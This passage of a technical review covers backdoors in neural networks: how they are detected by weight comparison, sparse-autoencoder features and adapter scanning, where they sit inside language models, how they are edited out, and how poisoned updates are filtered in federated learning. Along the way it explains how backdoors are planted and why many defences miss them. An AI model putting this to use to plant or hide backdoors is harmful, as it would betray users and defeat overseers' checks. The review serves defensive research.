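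Microsoft recommended comparing every checkpoint with the base model it is supposed to come from, both before deployment and after each update. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while the backdoors Microsoft studied make large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such anomalies. But reliable detection requires the unmodified weights, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told users that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

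Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model is best suited to finding backdoors that someone edited into the weights after the model left its developer and before it reached the user. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples comes from ordinary training, so its changes to the weights may be spread out like those of legitimate fine-tuning. If the poison was already in the base model's pretraining data, the comparison would show no difference.

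Microsoft also recommends limiting the damage in case detection fails. Agents should have only the permissions they need, run generated code in isolation and ask a person to approve high-impact actions. These measures complement the command checks that Hu and colleagues proposed.

### Why published results can look too good

Abad and colleagues looked at how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They analysed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, mostly from nine leading security and AI conferences, and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own.

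Over 73% of the papers tested their defences on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. So at least half of the papers used one of the small datasets but not ImageNet-1K. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, a method like Neural Cleanse has to run a hundred times as many searches, and there are many more chances for a clean label to look suspicious.

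Most tests also used simple, visible triggers and dirty-label poison. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, which Abad and colleagues consider more realistic, and almost never tested an attacker who knew about the defence. A detector that looks for mislabelled examples or small patches may do very well in such tests because the attacks in them usually contain these features.

The review also found that papers report too little about how defences behave when there is no attack, as Pichler and colleagues had noticed. Without those results, a method that damages clean models or often flags them could still appear successful. Papers almost never reported running time or memory use, although a method that takes days per model may be impractical for a company that has to check thousands of models.

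Abad and colleagues tested representative defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network architectures. The defences did substantially worse on the harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than published claims suggested. Success on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work elsewhere, though the experiments do not show that every defence fails on realistic data.

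Detection rates for language-model backdoors can also depend heavily on who chooses the test models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier methods on their own backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One method detected none of the fixed-text backdoors unless the researchers supplied the backdoor's exact behavior. They were comparing these methods with their own, so an independent test would be more convincing.

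### What a detection claim must report

A scanner's detection rate means little without its false positive rate. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 models in a public repository have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models would flag 88 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, almost half of the flagged models would have backdoors. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a single false positive. This is feasible for small models, since TrojAI built thousands of clean ones.

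The clean models must resemble the backdoored ones in every other respect. If all the backdoored models and none of the clean ones have had extra fine-tuning, a detector might only be detecting the fine-tuning. *TokenScanner* (2026), which looks for backdoors in small add-ons for image generators, shows one way to avoid this. For each attack setting where it was possible, the researchers trained 120 clean add-ons with the same configurations as the backdoored ones, leaving out only the backdoor.

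Researchers should also report how many different backdoors they tested, separately from how many models. Testing ten models trained with the same backdoor but different random seeds shows whether a result is repeatable, but not whether it generalises to other backdoors. For each backdoor, they should report the type of trigger, the behaviour it causes, whether the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, the poisoning budget, and the attack success rate. The success rate matters because missing a backdoor that barely works is a less serious failure than missing one that works every time.

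A claim that a method detects backdoors should state what the defender needed, such as the model's weights, clean data, a trusted model or knowledge of the behaviour to look for. Researchers should fix the cut-off before they see the test models, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any score separate the backdoored models from the clean ones. They should also report how much computation the method uses and test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

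If a scanner returns a trigger, the user can add it to new prompts and see whether it works, so a false positive wastes little time. With only a suspicion score, the user has nothing to check. Even a trigger that works may be natural rather than planted, and testing the same string on comparable clean models would help to rule that out.

In the repository example, a model that passes the scanner with the 5% false positive rate has about a 0.013% chance of having a backdoor, down from 0.1% before the scan. This eightfold reduction applies only if the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors actually in the repository. If most of them are a type it cannot detect, passing the scan changes the odds very little.

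## Where backdoor behaviour sits in a model's components

A scanner's result applies to a whole model, but someone who wants to repair the model, or who assembled it from several suppliers' parts, also needs to know which part is responsible. Researchers who try to locate the behaviour inside the model may find a part whose activity changes whenever the trigger is present, or a part that stops the behaviour when they disable it. Disabling a part that responds to the trigger does not necessarily stop the behaviour.

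### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one in its embedding table. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its results. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, through many units called heads that work in parallel. An MLP layer transforms each token's numbers separately. The stream after layer l is therefore

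h_l = h_(l−1) + (attention output of layer l) + (MLP output of layer l)

and the model predicts the next token from the final numbers at the last position.

A single number in the stream seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a part's numbers x as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

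Here b is a constant, each d is a feature, and each a is that feature's activity, which is usually zero. Researchers can set a feature's activity to zero (ablation) or add the feature where it would not normally occur (steering).

### The path of a harmless backdoor

Much of the evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and software can recognise the output language.

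Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads involved in the backdoor in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They used activation patching, which copies the activity of one part of a model from one run into another. They recorded each head's average activity on texts with the real trigger and inserted it into runs with a fake trigger of the same length. If this made the foreign-language continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same method to find the heads that matter when a text is in French or German from the start.

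Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads on the two lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance would give less than 0.01. The backdoor thus seems to use components that the model already uses for ordinary language. A detector that looks for unusual activity could miss it, and removing the shared heads could damage normal output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models became worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, disabling them had no significant effect on French, so a head can carry information about the trigger without being necessary for the behaviour.

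Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model in more detail. They scored how strongly the model preferred French words to English ones and measured how much of the trigger's effect each part could restore:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

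In the corrupted run, the trigger has been destroyed. If the score is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 without it, a component that raises the score from −0.9 to 3.1 recovers about 63% of the difference.

The researchers found that the backdoor works in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens at the last position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. In the last layer, the MLP turns it into a preference for French words, and this MLP alone recovers 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer removed at least about 95% of the effect. It could also make the output nonsensical, because ordinary information passes through the same position. The researchers did not measure that damage systematically.

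The middle stage is the hardest for a defender. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered text as English. Corrupting the signal stopped the switch, so the signal was still present. The researchers suggest that it travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally separates the two languages. That explanation is less certain than the probes' failure, because the normal direction was poorly defined in those layers.

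The results also depended on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. Replacing it with random noise produced gibberish in six of the ten cases they read. When they replaced it with common English words instead, patching layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onwards, so the last stage is better established than the exact start of the first. The two Gaperon studies also differ in the attention layers they highlight. In one, the heads most clearly shared with ordinary French in the 8-billion-weight model were in layers 27 and 30. In the other, Kulumba and colleagues found the largest attention effect in layer 17 and could not explain its role. The studies used different baselines and measures, which may account for the difference.

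### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to test whether the features that reveal the trigger also control the language switch. They compared three kinds of text: English prompts with the trigger, ordinary requests for a translation into French or German, and random samples from the pretraining data with the trigger removed. The translation requests matter because a feature that responds to the trigger may respond to any request for French.

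They rated each feature as a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur on the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it activates):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature scores 1 if it activates on every triggered prompt and nowhere else. Separately, a feature counted as a means of control if ablating it suppressed the triggered language switch or if steering with it produced the foreign language without the trigger. Because replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can itself disturb a backdoor, the researchers counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time after that replacement alone.

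In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, attention, MLP and residual-stream features all reached an F1 of 1.0 for detecting the French trigger. Steering with attention or MLP features produced French at most 2% of the time, while steering with a residual-stream feature produced it 89% of the time. Removing selected residual-stream features reduced triggered French from 82% to 3%. In one attention SAE with a perfect detector, removing the selected features had no effect. A defender who chose features to delete by F1 alone could therefore leave the backdoor intact.

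Removing the German residual-stream features cut triggered German from 92% to 0%, but steering with them never produced German more than 1% of the time in the layer-by-layer tests. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. The shortage of German data may not be the whole explanation, because steering with a German feature from an SAE trained without any triggers produced German in 93% of attempts.

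These are the best results from a search over many SAE settings, so they show what is possible, not what a typical SAE would achieve. The best French result is still convincing, because a single SAE provided a near-perfect detector, successful steering and successful ablation. Detection and ablation worked much less well after the final layer. The best French feature there had 95% recall but only 19% precision, for an F1 of 0.32, and removing the selected features did not reduce French output, which went from 71% to 77%. By that point the output language was already set, and the features mostly reflected it.

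Most of the SAEs were trained with the trigger in 0.02% or 1% of their data. The researchers also trained some without it, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. With these SAEs, the best French detector in layer 26 had an F1 of only 0.17. Ablation still reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which features to remove by using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have.

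### One backdoor, several triggers

A backdoor may respond to inputs that the attacker never used in training. Kulumba and colleagues tested this by rearranging the three words of the French trigger. The original order activated the backdoor 98.9% of the time, four other orders about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal 69.8%. A filter that blocked only the original phrase would miss all five variants. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words mostly broke the trigger, so the backdoor depended more on the words than on their order.

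Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested fragments of triggers that made models answer harmful requests. On one Llama model, the full triggers worked on 66–70% of 50 questions and the fragments on 30–70%. A search program also found strings that looked nothing like the original triggers but worked about as often. On the same model, the new strings worked on an average of 80.3% of 712 harmful requests, compared with 82.4% for the original triggers.

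Some of these strings may not be triggers for the planted backdoor. Training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals in general, and similar search programs can find strings that make clean models answer harmful requests. Running the same search on a matched clean model would show how many of the successes depend on the backdoor.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) report in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that two repair methods for image classifiers reduced the original trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 7% and 21%, where chance is about 10%. Other changes to the images still produced the attacker's label 63–87% of the time. Abad and colleagues argue that these changes shift the model's internal numbers in the same direction as the trigger, which is some evidence of a common mechanism. But carefully altered images also fool clean classifiers, so the same search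 on clean classifiers would be needed to measure how much of the remaining risk comes from the backdoor. The results do show that a low success rate for the original trigger does not make a model safe.

### Removing the behaviour from the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edit a model so that its layers can no longer write the backdoor's signal into the residual stream. They assume that the defender already knows the trigger. The defender averages the model's internal activity over its answers to triggered prompts, does the same for ordinary prompts, and uses the difference to calculate a backdoor direction b of length 1. If W is the matrix through which a layer writes its output, the simplest edit is

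W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Whatever the layer computes, its output then has no component along b.

Unfortunately, b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so this edit also makes the model less safe. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract along u, the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

If b = (0.8, 0.6) and the single refusal direction is (0, 1), then u = (0.8, 0). A layer output of (5, 2) has a component of 5.2 along b. The edited layer outputs (−1.5, 2), which has no component along b and still has a refusal component of 2. Because edits to early layers change what later layers receive, the full method works through the layers in order and corrects the remaining drift. The table shows the results for one attack on a Gemma model with 4 billion weights.

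| Refusal directions preserved | Attack success rate | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| One | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
| Four, with corrections | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Across six attacks, the full method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on this model, and from 99.1% to 5.0% on a Qwen model of similar size. General capability fell by less than 1% on both. The method worked least well when the backdoor made the model refuse, leaving an attack success rate of up to 15.5%. All these figures are for the trigger that the defender used to calculate b, so they do not show whether a rearranged or unrelated trigger would still work.

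Li and colleagues remove backdoors by scaling down the weights of individual neurons in the MLP layers. They choose neurons whose activity changes sharply when a string found by their search is present. Changing about 0.1% of the neurons cut the original triggers' average success rate over five models from 65.2% to 2.5%. They state that the defender does not need to know the exact trigger. However, their search accepts a string only if its success rate is at least 90% of the original trigger's, and a defender who did not know the trigger could not set that threshold.

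The original triggers stopped working even though the researchers had chosen the neurons using other strings, which suggests that the triggers and those strings rely on the same neurons. The edit may also have made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests in general. Fine-tuning on safety examples, which does not use the trigger, reduced the success rate to 1–3% on three of the five models.

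For image classifiers, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, need some clean images but no knowledge of the trigger. For each class k, they find the smallest shift s in the network's last internal representation that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

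Here x_i is the representation of image i, and w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes (constant terms are left out). An unusually small shift suggests that the class is the attacker's target. The defender then fine-tunes the network to give the correct label even when the shift is present. The method resembles Neural Cleanse but searches over internal activations instead of pixels, so the trigger need not be a small patch. Iwahana and colleagues report that it removes backdoors better than earlier methods on three datasets. It assumes that the trigger moves most images in roughly the same internal direction, and that the target class needs an unusually small shift compared with the other classes.

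### Adapters

An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. The most common type for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a layer's output from W₀h to

y = W₀h + (α/r)·B(Ah)

where h is the layer's input, A compresses it to r numbers, B expands these to full size, and α sets the strength of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 16, A and B contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. People share thousands of such adapters online. If the base model is trustworthy, a defender already knows that any backdoor must be in the adapter.

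In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) check adapters for backdoors without running them. Their detector calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, including how far a single direction dominates the adapter's change to the matrix. They trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families. It then correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters in each family. But the poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as those used in training, and the attacker did not try to evade the detector. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, the results are also compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%.

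The weight changes that reveal a poisoned adapter may differ from one set of adapters to another. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of how much the weights changed separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the overall size of the change to be among their weakest clues. The two studies measured different layers of different models, so their results do not conflict, but a detection cut-off from one may be useless in the other.

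Another approach is to leave the adapter in place and reject inputs that seem to contain a trigger. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) monitor the compressed numbers Ah at the 5% of attachment points that vary least on clean prompts. A trigger tends to cause a large spike at a few tokens. In tests on 75 adapters from a standard benchmark, the method rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs, and they report a small error rate on clean ones. The method needs clean prompts to set its threshold, but no examples of the trigger.

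Repair without the trigger has been less successful. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, compare how a trusted base model and the same model with a suspect adapter represent harmful and harmless requests, then steer the adapted model back towards the base model's way of refusing. This reduced average attack success rates from 74–78% across three models to about 40% on two of them and 50% on the third, while accuracy on the ordinary task fell by about one to two points. Three other defences barely reduced the success rates. All five attacks made the model answer harmful requests. A backdoor that inserted faulty code, for example, might leave the model's refusals unchanged, in which case this method would not correct it.

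### Other parts, and parts in combination

Kulumba and colleagues studied the Gaperon backdoor and found that the embeddings contained all the information needed to identify the trigger, but this information had no effect until the attention heads assembled it. Checking the embedding table would not have exposed the backdoor, because the table can show how a model represents each token but not what later layers do with a sequence of tokens.

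An encoder turns an image or text into a list of numbers for another model to use. In an image classifier, all the layers before the last one act as an encoder. Abad and colleagues took the internal representations of clean images and moved them in the direction the trigger normally shifts them. Moving them 60% of the usual distance raised the average probability of the attacker's label from 7% to about 90%. A developer who reused those layers as an encoder could therefore inherit the trigger's effect, although a newly trained last layer would determine which label the trigger produced. The earlier work on weight poisoning showed that backdoors in pretrained language models can survive a user's fine-tuning.

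A reward model scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. If the reward model is trained on poisoned human preference data to score bad answers highly when a trigger is present, the language model can learn the behaviour from those scores. Developers do not usually release the reward model with the language model, so someone who finds the backdoor may be unable to trace it to its source. The developer could look for the backdoor earlier by comparing the reward model's scores for the same answers with and without suspected triggers.

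Checking one part can also miss problems that depend on how the parts fit together. The adapter defences above assume a clean base model, so an adapter could pass every test and still run on a poisoned model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fusing a backdoored adapter with another can preserve both the backdoor and the ordinary skill. Obidov and colleagues found that merging an adapter into the base model dilutes the signals that detectors use. Someone who receives only the merged weights has no separate adapter to inspect. Defenders should check adapters before merging them and test the assembled model afterwards. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest a similar approach for datasets, testing the mixture as well as its parts.

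### What further research needs

These findings are hard to compare because the studies differ in the component examined, the behaviour planted and the training method. The Gaperon experiments concern a language switch learned in pretraining, most of the adapter studies concern fine-tuned models that answer harmful requests, and the image studies concern wrong labels. If researchers detect a trigger from attention features in one study and from adapter weights in another, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers could separate their effects by planting the same harmless behaviour through pretraining, full fine-tuning and an adapter, in several architectures, and running the same tests on each. Antoun and colleagues tried a second model family, Apertus, but its trigger did not work reliably, possibly because its developers had included only 50 poisoned conversations, each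 repeated twice.

Studies of components need matched clean models as much as tests of scanners do. Lasnier and colleagues compared real and fake triggers within one poisoned model, because two separately trained models can differ in ways unrelated to the trigger. This comparison isolates the model's response to the real trigger, but a clean model is still needed to show whether the search would have found something resembling a trigger anyway. A clean set of adapters should include some whose legitimate training also weakened refusals, since a detector could mistake that change for a backdoor.

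Every claim about where a backdoor sits should be supported by a causal test. Researchers could remove the suspected features, remove the same number of randomly chosen features in a separate test, and report how each removal affects the backdoor and normal performance. For the language switch, normal performance would include the model's ordinary French. Without these comparisons, a method that disables a backdoor by damaging the whole model might look precise.

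Methods also need testing on cases where the defender really does not know the trigger. One research group could plant the backdoors, and a second could choose the features, neurons and thresholds without seeing triggered examples. The first group could then test the repaired models with the original triggers, rearranged versions of them and any substitutes it could find.

Finally, researchers need to study behaviours less artificial than a language switch. A switch to French shows in the next word, so researchers can measure it at one position. When an agent runs the wrong command after ten ordinary steps, the trigger's signal may have passed through many positions, or through text the agent wrote between steps. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse the model's existing components, as the language triggers do. Researchers could test this safely in a closed environment,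 using an agent that chooses a wrong but harmless tool under a particular condition.

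## Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning

Unlike a user who downloads a finished model, a developer who uses federated learning takes part in every step of training and could in principle throw out a poisoned contribution before it reaches the model. This is difficult because the training data stay with the participants, who send the server only their updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists examples of federated learning that include Google's phone keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Cross-device training involves thousands to billions of devices, of which only a few take part at a time. In cross-silo training, up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part every time.

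### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks m participants at random and sends them the joint model's current weights, w.
2. Each chosen participant i trains the model on its own data, which gives new weights w_i.
3. The participant sends back its update, Δ_i = w_i − w.
4. The server adds the average update to the joint model:

w_new = w + (Δ_1 + … + Δ_m) / m

An update has one number for every weight, so a model with ten million weights produces updates of ten million numbers each. In the simplest version of federated learning, the server receives each update and can identify its sender. It does not receive the training examples used to produce the update, and it cannot verify that the participant ran the agreed training procedure. An attacker who controls a participant's software can therefore tamper with the update as well as the data. The server can test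 the new joint model, but a targeted attack barely changes the test score.

### What makes an update hard to judge

A federated server cannot use methods that search the training data, because it does not have access to the examples. Participants could screen their own data, but a malicious participant has no reason to.

Honest updates also differ from one another, because people type differently and hospitals treat different patients. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, conclude that such differences undermine robust aggregation. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, measured how such differences affect two defenses that check an update's direction. When every participant had a similar mix of CIFAR-10 images,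 a backdoor succeeded 2.88% of the time against one defense and 3.82% against the other. The rates rose to 94.07% and 77.58% when the mix varied between participants.

Sometimes the server cannot see individual updates. Updates can leak the data behind them, as *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a typical version, each pair of participants shares a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two participants have updates of 1.0 and 3.0 and share the number 57.3, they send 58.3 and −54.3. Neither number reveals anything alone, but they add up to the correct total of 4.0.

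### Robust aggregation and the honest outlier

If five participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0 for a single weight, the mean is 1.4, although four of the five are close to 1.0. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. The table shows the results of applying several rules to these five numbers. The last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for each rule on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants whose data differed.

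| Rule | What it does | Result | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | 1.4 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, averages the rest | 1.03 | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding, with a limit of 1.5 | Shrinks 3.0 to 1.5, then averages | 1.1 | 86.6% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | 46.9% |

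Using the median limits the effect of the 3.0, which is the right result if that update is poisoned. But the 3.0 could also come from a hospital that treats a rare disease, and the median would then exclude the update from the only participant with data on that disease. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers can distinguish them.

Under secure aggregation, the server would receive only the total, 7.0. It could divide by five to get the mean, but it could not work out the median, because five identical updates of 1.4 would produce the same total.

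Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, found that Krum does exclude honest participants. They gave ten honest participants correctly labelled photographs of one airline's planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10. An attacker had similar photographs with wrong labels. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the closest updates, accepted their updates only occasionally, when more than one of the ten took part in the same round.

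Excluding such participants may also help the attacker. In all five of the researchers' tasks, attacks on rare inputs became less effective when honest participants held more of those inputs with correct labels. Their training partly erased the backdoor, so a rule that rejects these participants discards some of the updates that best counteract it.

### What a single participant could do

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a single attacker, chosen in a single round, could make the joint model give the attacker's answer on every test of the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, compromising eight was enough for a 50% success rate. Attackers who could poison only data, not updates, needed 400.

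Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues note that the single-round attack required a nearly finished model and accurate knowledge of details such as the number of participants. They describe a follow-up study in which limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped the attack. Their own attacks, on inputs too rare to appear in ordinary test data, got past these defences when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious.

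### How hard is detection in theory?

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also proved three results about finished networks, whether or not their training was federated.

One links backdoors to evasion attacks. Suppose that altering each of k target inputs by less than ε would make a network give the attacker's answers. Under a condition on one of its layers, there is then a change to that layer's weights that produces the same answers on the unaltered targets and leaves the answers on a given set of ordinary examples intact. The size of the change is at most

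‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε·√k / ρ

where W and W′ are the layer's weights before and after, and ρ (the smallest singular value) measures how distinct the layer's representations of the examples are. With ε = 0.1, k = 25 and ρ = 5, the change is at most 0.1. Ruling out backdoors is therefore at least as hard as making a network immune to evasion, which the researchers call a major open problem. However, the condition requires the layer to produce at least as many numbers as there are examples. The theorem also shows only that such weights exist, which does not mean that an attacker with one update among many could steer training towards them.

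Checking a network exactly for backdoors is also hard. Deciding whether a given network ever differs from a function that returns the right answer to every input is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But this test treats every wrong answer as a backdoor, and a defender who only wants to catch most attacks may have an easier task.

A backdoor can occupy a region of the input space so small that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss it. For example, a network might go wrong only when the average of its 3,072 input values exceeds 0.75. If the values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability of this is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. Everywhere else the network matches the correct function exactly, so comparing the two there gives no hint about where to look.

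These results don't consider the updates that produced the model, which a federated server may have. A backdoor that is nearly impossible to find in the finished network could still have left signs in those updates.

### How many participants could an attacker control?

Studies often assume that attackers control 20% or more of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that 25% of the Google keyboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who can only tamper with data, and 0.01% for those who must break into each device. At these levels, with plain averaging, data tampering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%, and attacks from compromised devices lowered it to 82.9%. With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by at most about one point, and simple norm-bounding did as well as more elaborate rules.

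Random selection explains much of this. If 0.01% of participants are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, about 99.5% of rounds include no attacker.

These experiments tested only indiscriminate poisoning, which the researchers considered the greater threat to deployed systems. A targeted attacker needs to change far fewer of the model's answers. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, the eight compromised participants were exactly 0.01% of the total, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues later called realistic. Norm-bounding might still have stopped that attack.

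Later work tests their argument only indirectly. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated published backdoor attacks with randomly selected participants. One attack, which had originally relied on all the attackers taking part together, now succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on a set of handwritten characters, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for an ordinary backdoor. This supports the view that convenient assumptions about participation exaggerate the danger. But 10% of participants were compromised, a hundred times the higher realistic limit of 0.1%. At that level, norm-bounding reduced the ordinary backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 only from 58.2% to 48.9%. Neither study shows whether norm-bounding would stop targeted poisoning by 0.1% of participants.

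Such percentages mean little in a federation of 20 hospitals, where one compromised hospital is 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that break-ins are unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. These safeguards may make attacks rare, but they don't help a server detect one.

### Comparing the directions of updates

The method that Xu, Zhang and Hu propose, AlignIns, looks at where an update points instead of how large it is. The server first calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the joint model, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite:

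cosine similarity = ⟨Δ_i, w⟩ / (‖Δ_i‖·‖w‖)

AlignIns then takes the 30% of numbers in the update with the largest absolute values and counts how many have the same sign as most other participants' numbers for those weights. It rejects any update that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure, then limits the size of the remaining updates and averages them.

In the main experiments, four of the 20 participants were malicious, and all 20 had similar data. Three attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.21% of the time on average with the defense, compared with 61.68% with plain averaging and 2.06% with an ideal filter that removed exactly the malicious updates. Clean accuracy was 88.64%, compared with 89.47% for plain averaging without an attack. In a test with 100 participants, 20 of whom took part in each round, one attack succeeded 0.92% of the time with similar data and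 1.90% with varied data.

A cut-off of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a bell curve and the two measures were independent, about half of the honest updates would fail at least one check. The real share may be smaller, because poisoned outliers increase the standard deviation. When everyone has similar data, losing these updates reduces accuracy only slightly, since the remaining participants can supply the same information, but they can't replace the information from a participant with unusual data.

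Xu, Zhang and Hu also prove a guarantee for n participants of whom b, fewer than a third, are malicious. If the filter keeps enough updates, the squared distance between its average and the honest average is at most

(1 + b/(n − 2b)) · C

where C grows with the differences between honest participants. The first factor is 1.33 for four attackers among 20 and 1.75 for six. The guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the weights in a round, but a small movement may be enough for a backdoor.

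### Results from an independent benchmark

Dao and colleagues tested six other detectors on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, ten of them compromised, and chose ten participants for each round. In the table, precision is the share of flagged updates that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that were flagged. All figures are percentages and are for an ordinary backdoor.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attack success |
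|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.2 |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 |

The researchers measured precision only in rounds with at least one attacker. About 15% of the updates in those rounds would be malicious, so flagging updates at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator had lower precision than that, and the attack succeeded more often with them than with no detector. These detectors mostly removed honest updates, which left the attackers with a larger share of the average.

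Multi-Krum did much better, but the researchers told it how many malicious updates each round contained. A real server would not know this.

One attack succeeded 100% of the time against all six detectors, even though BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of its updates. But the attack's trigger already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Some of its success therefore came from evasion, which no filter on updates can prevent.

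### Inspecting what a submitted model computes

A server can run each submitted model on a few examples instead of comparing weights. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) uses 64 examples to measure how much each model's internal representations have shifted from the joint model's, and how varied those shifts are. The shifts varied less in malicious participants' models, by 68% on average along the five main directions. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor having to send many different inputs to the same small region, whereas honest training on varied data produces varied changes. An honest participant with very uniform data might also show little variation.

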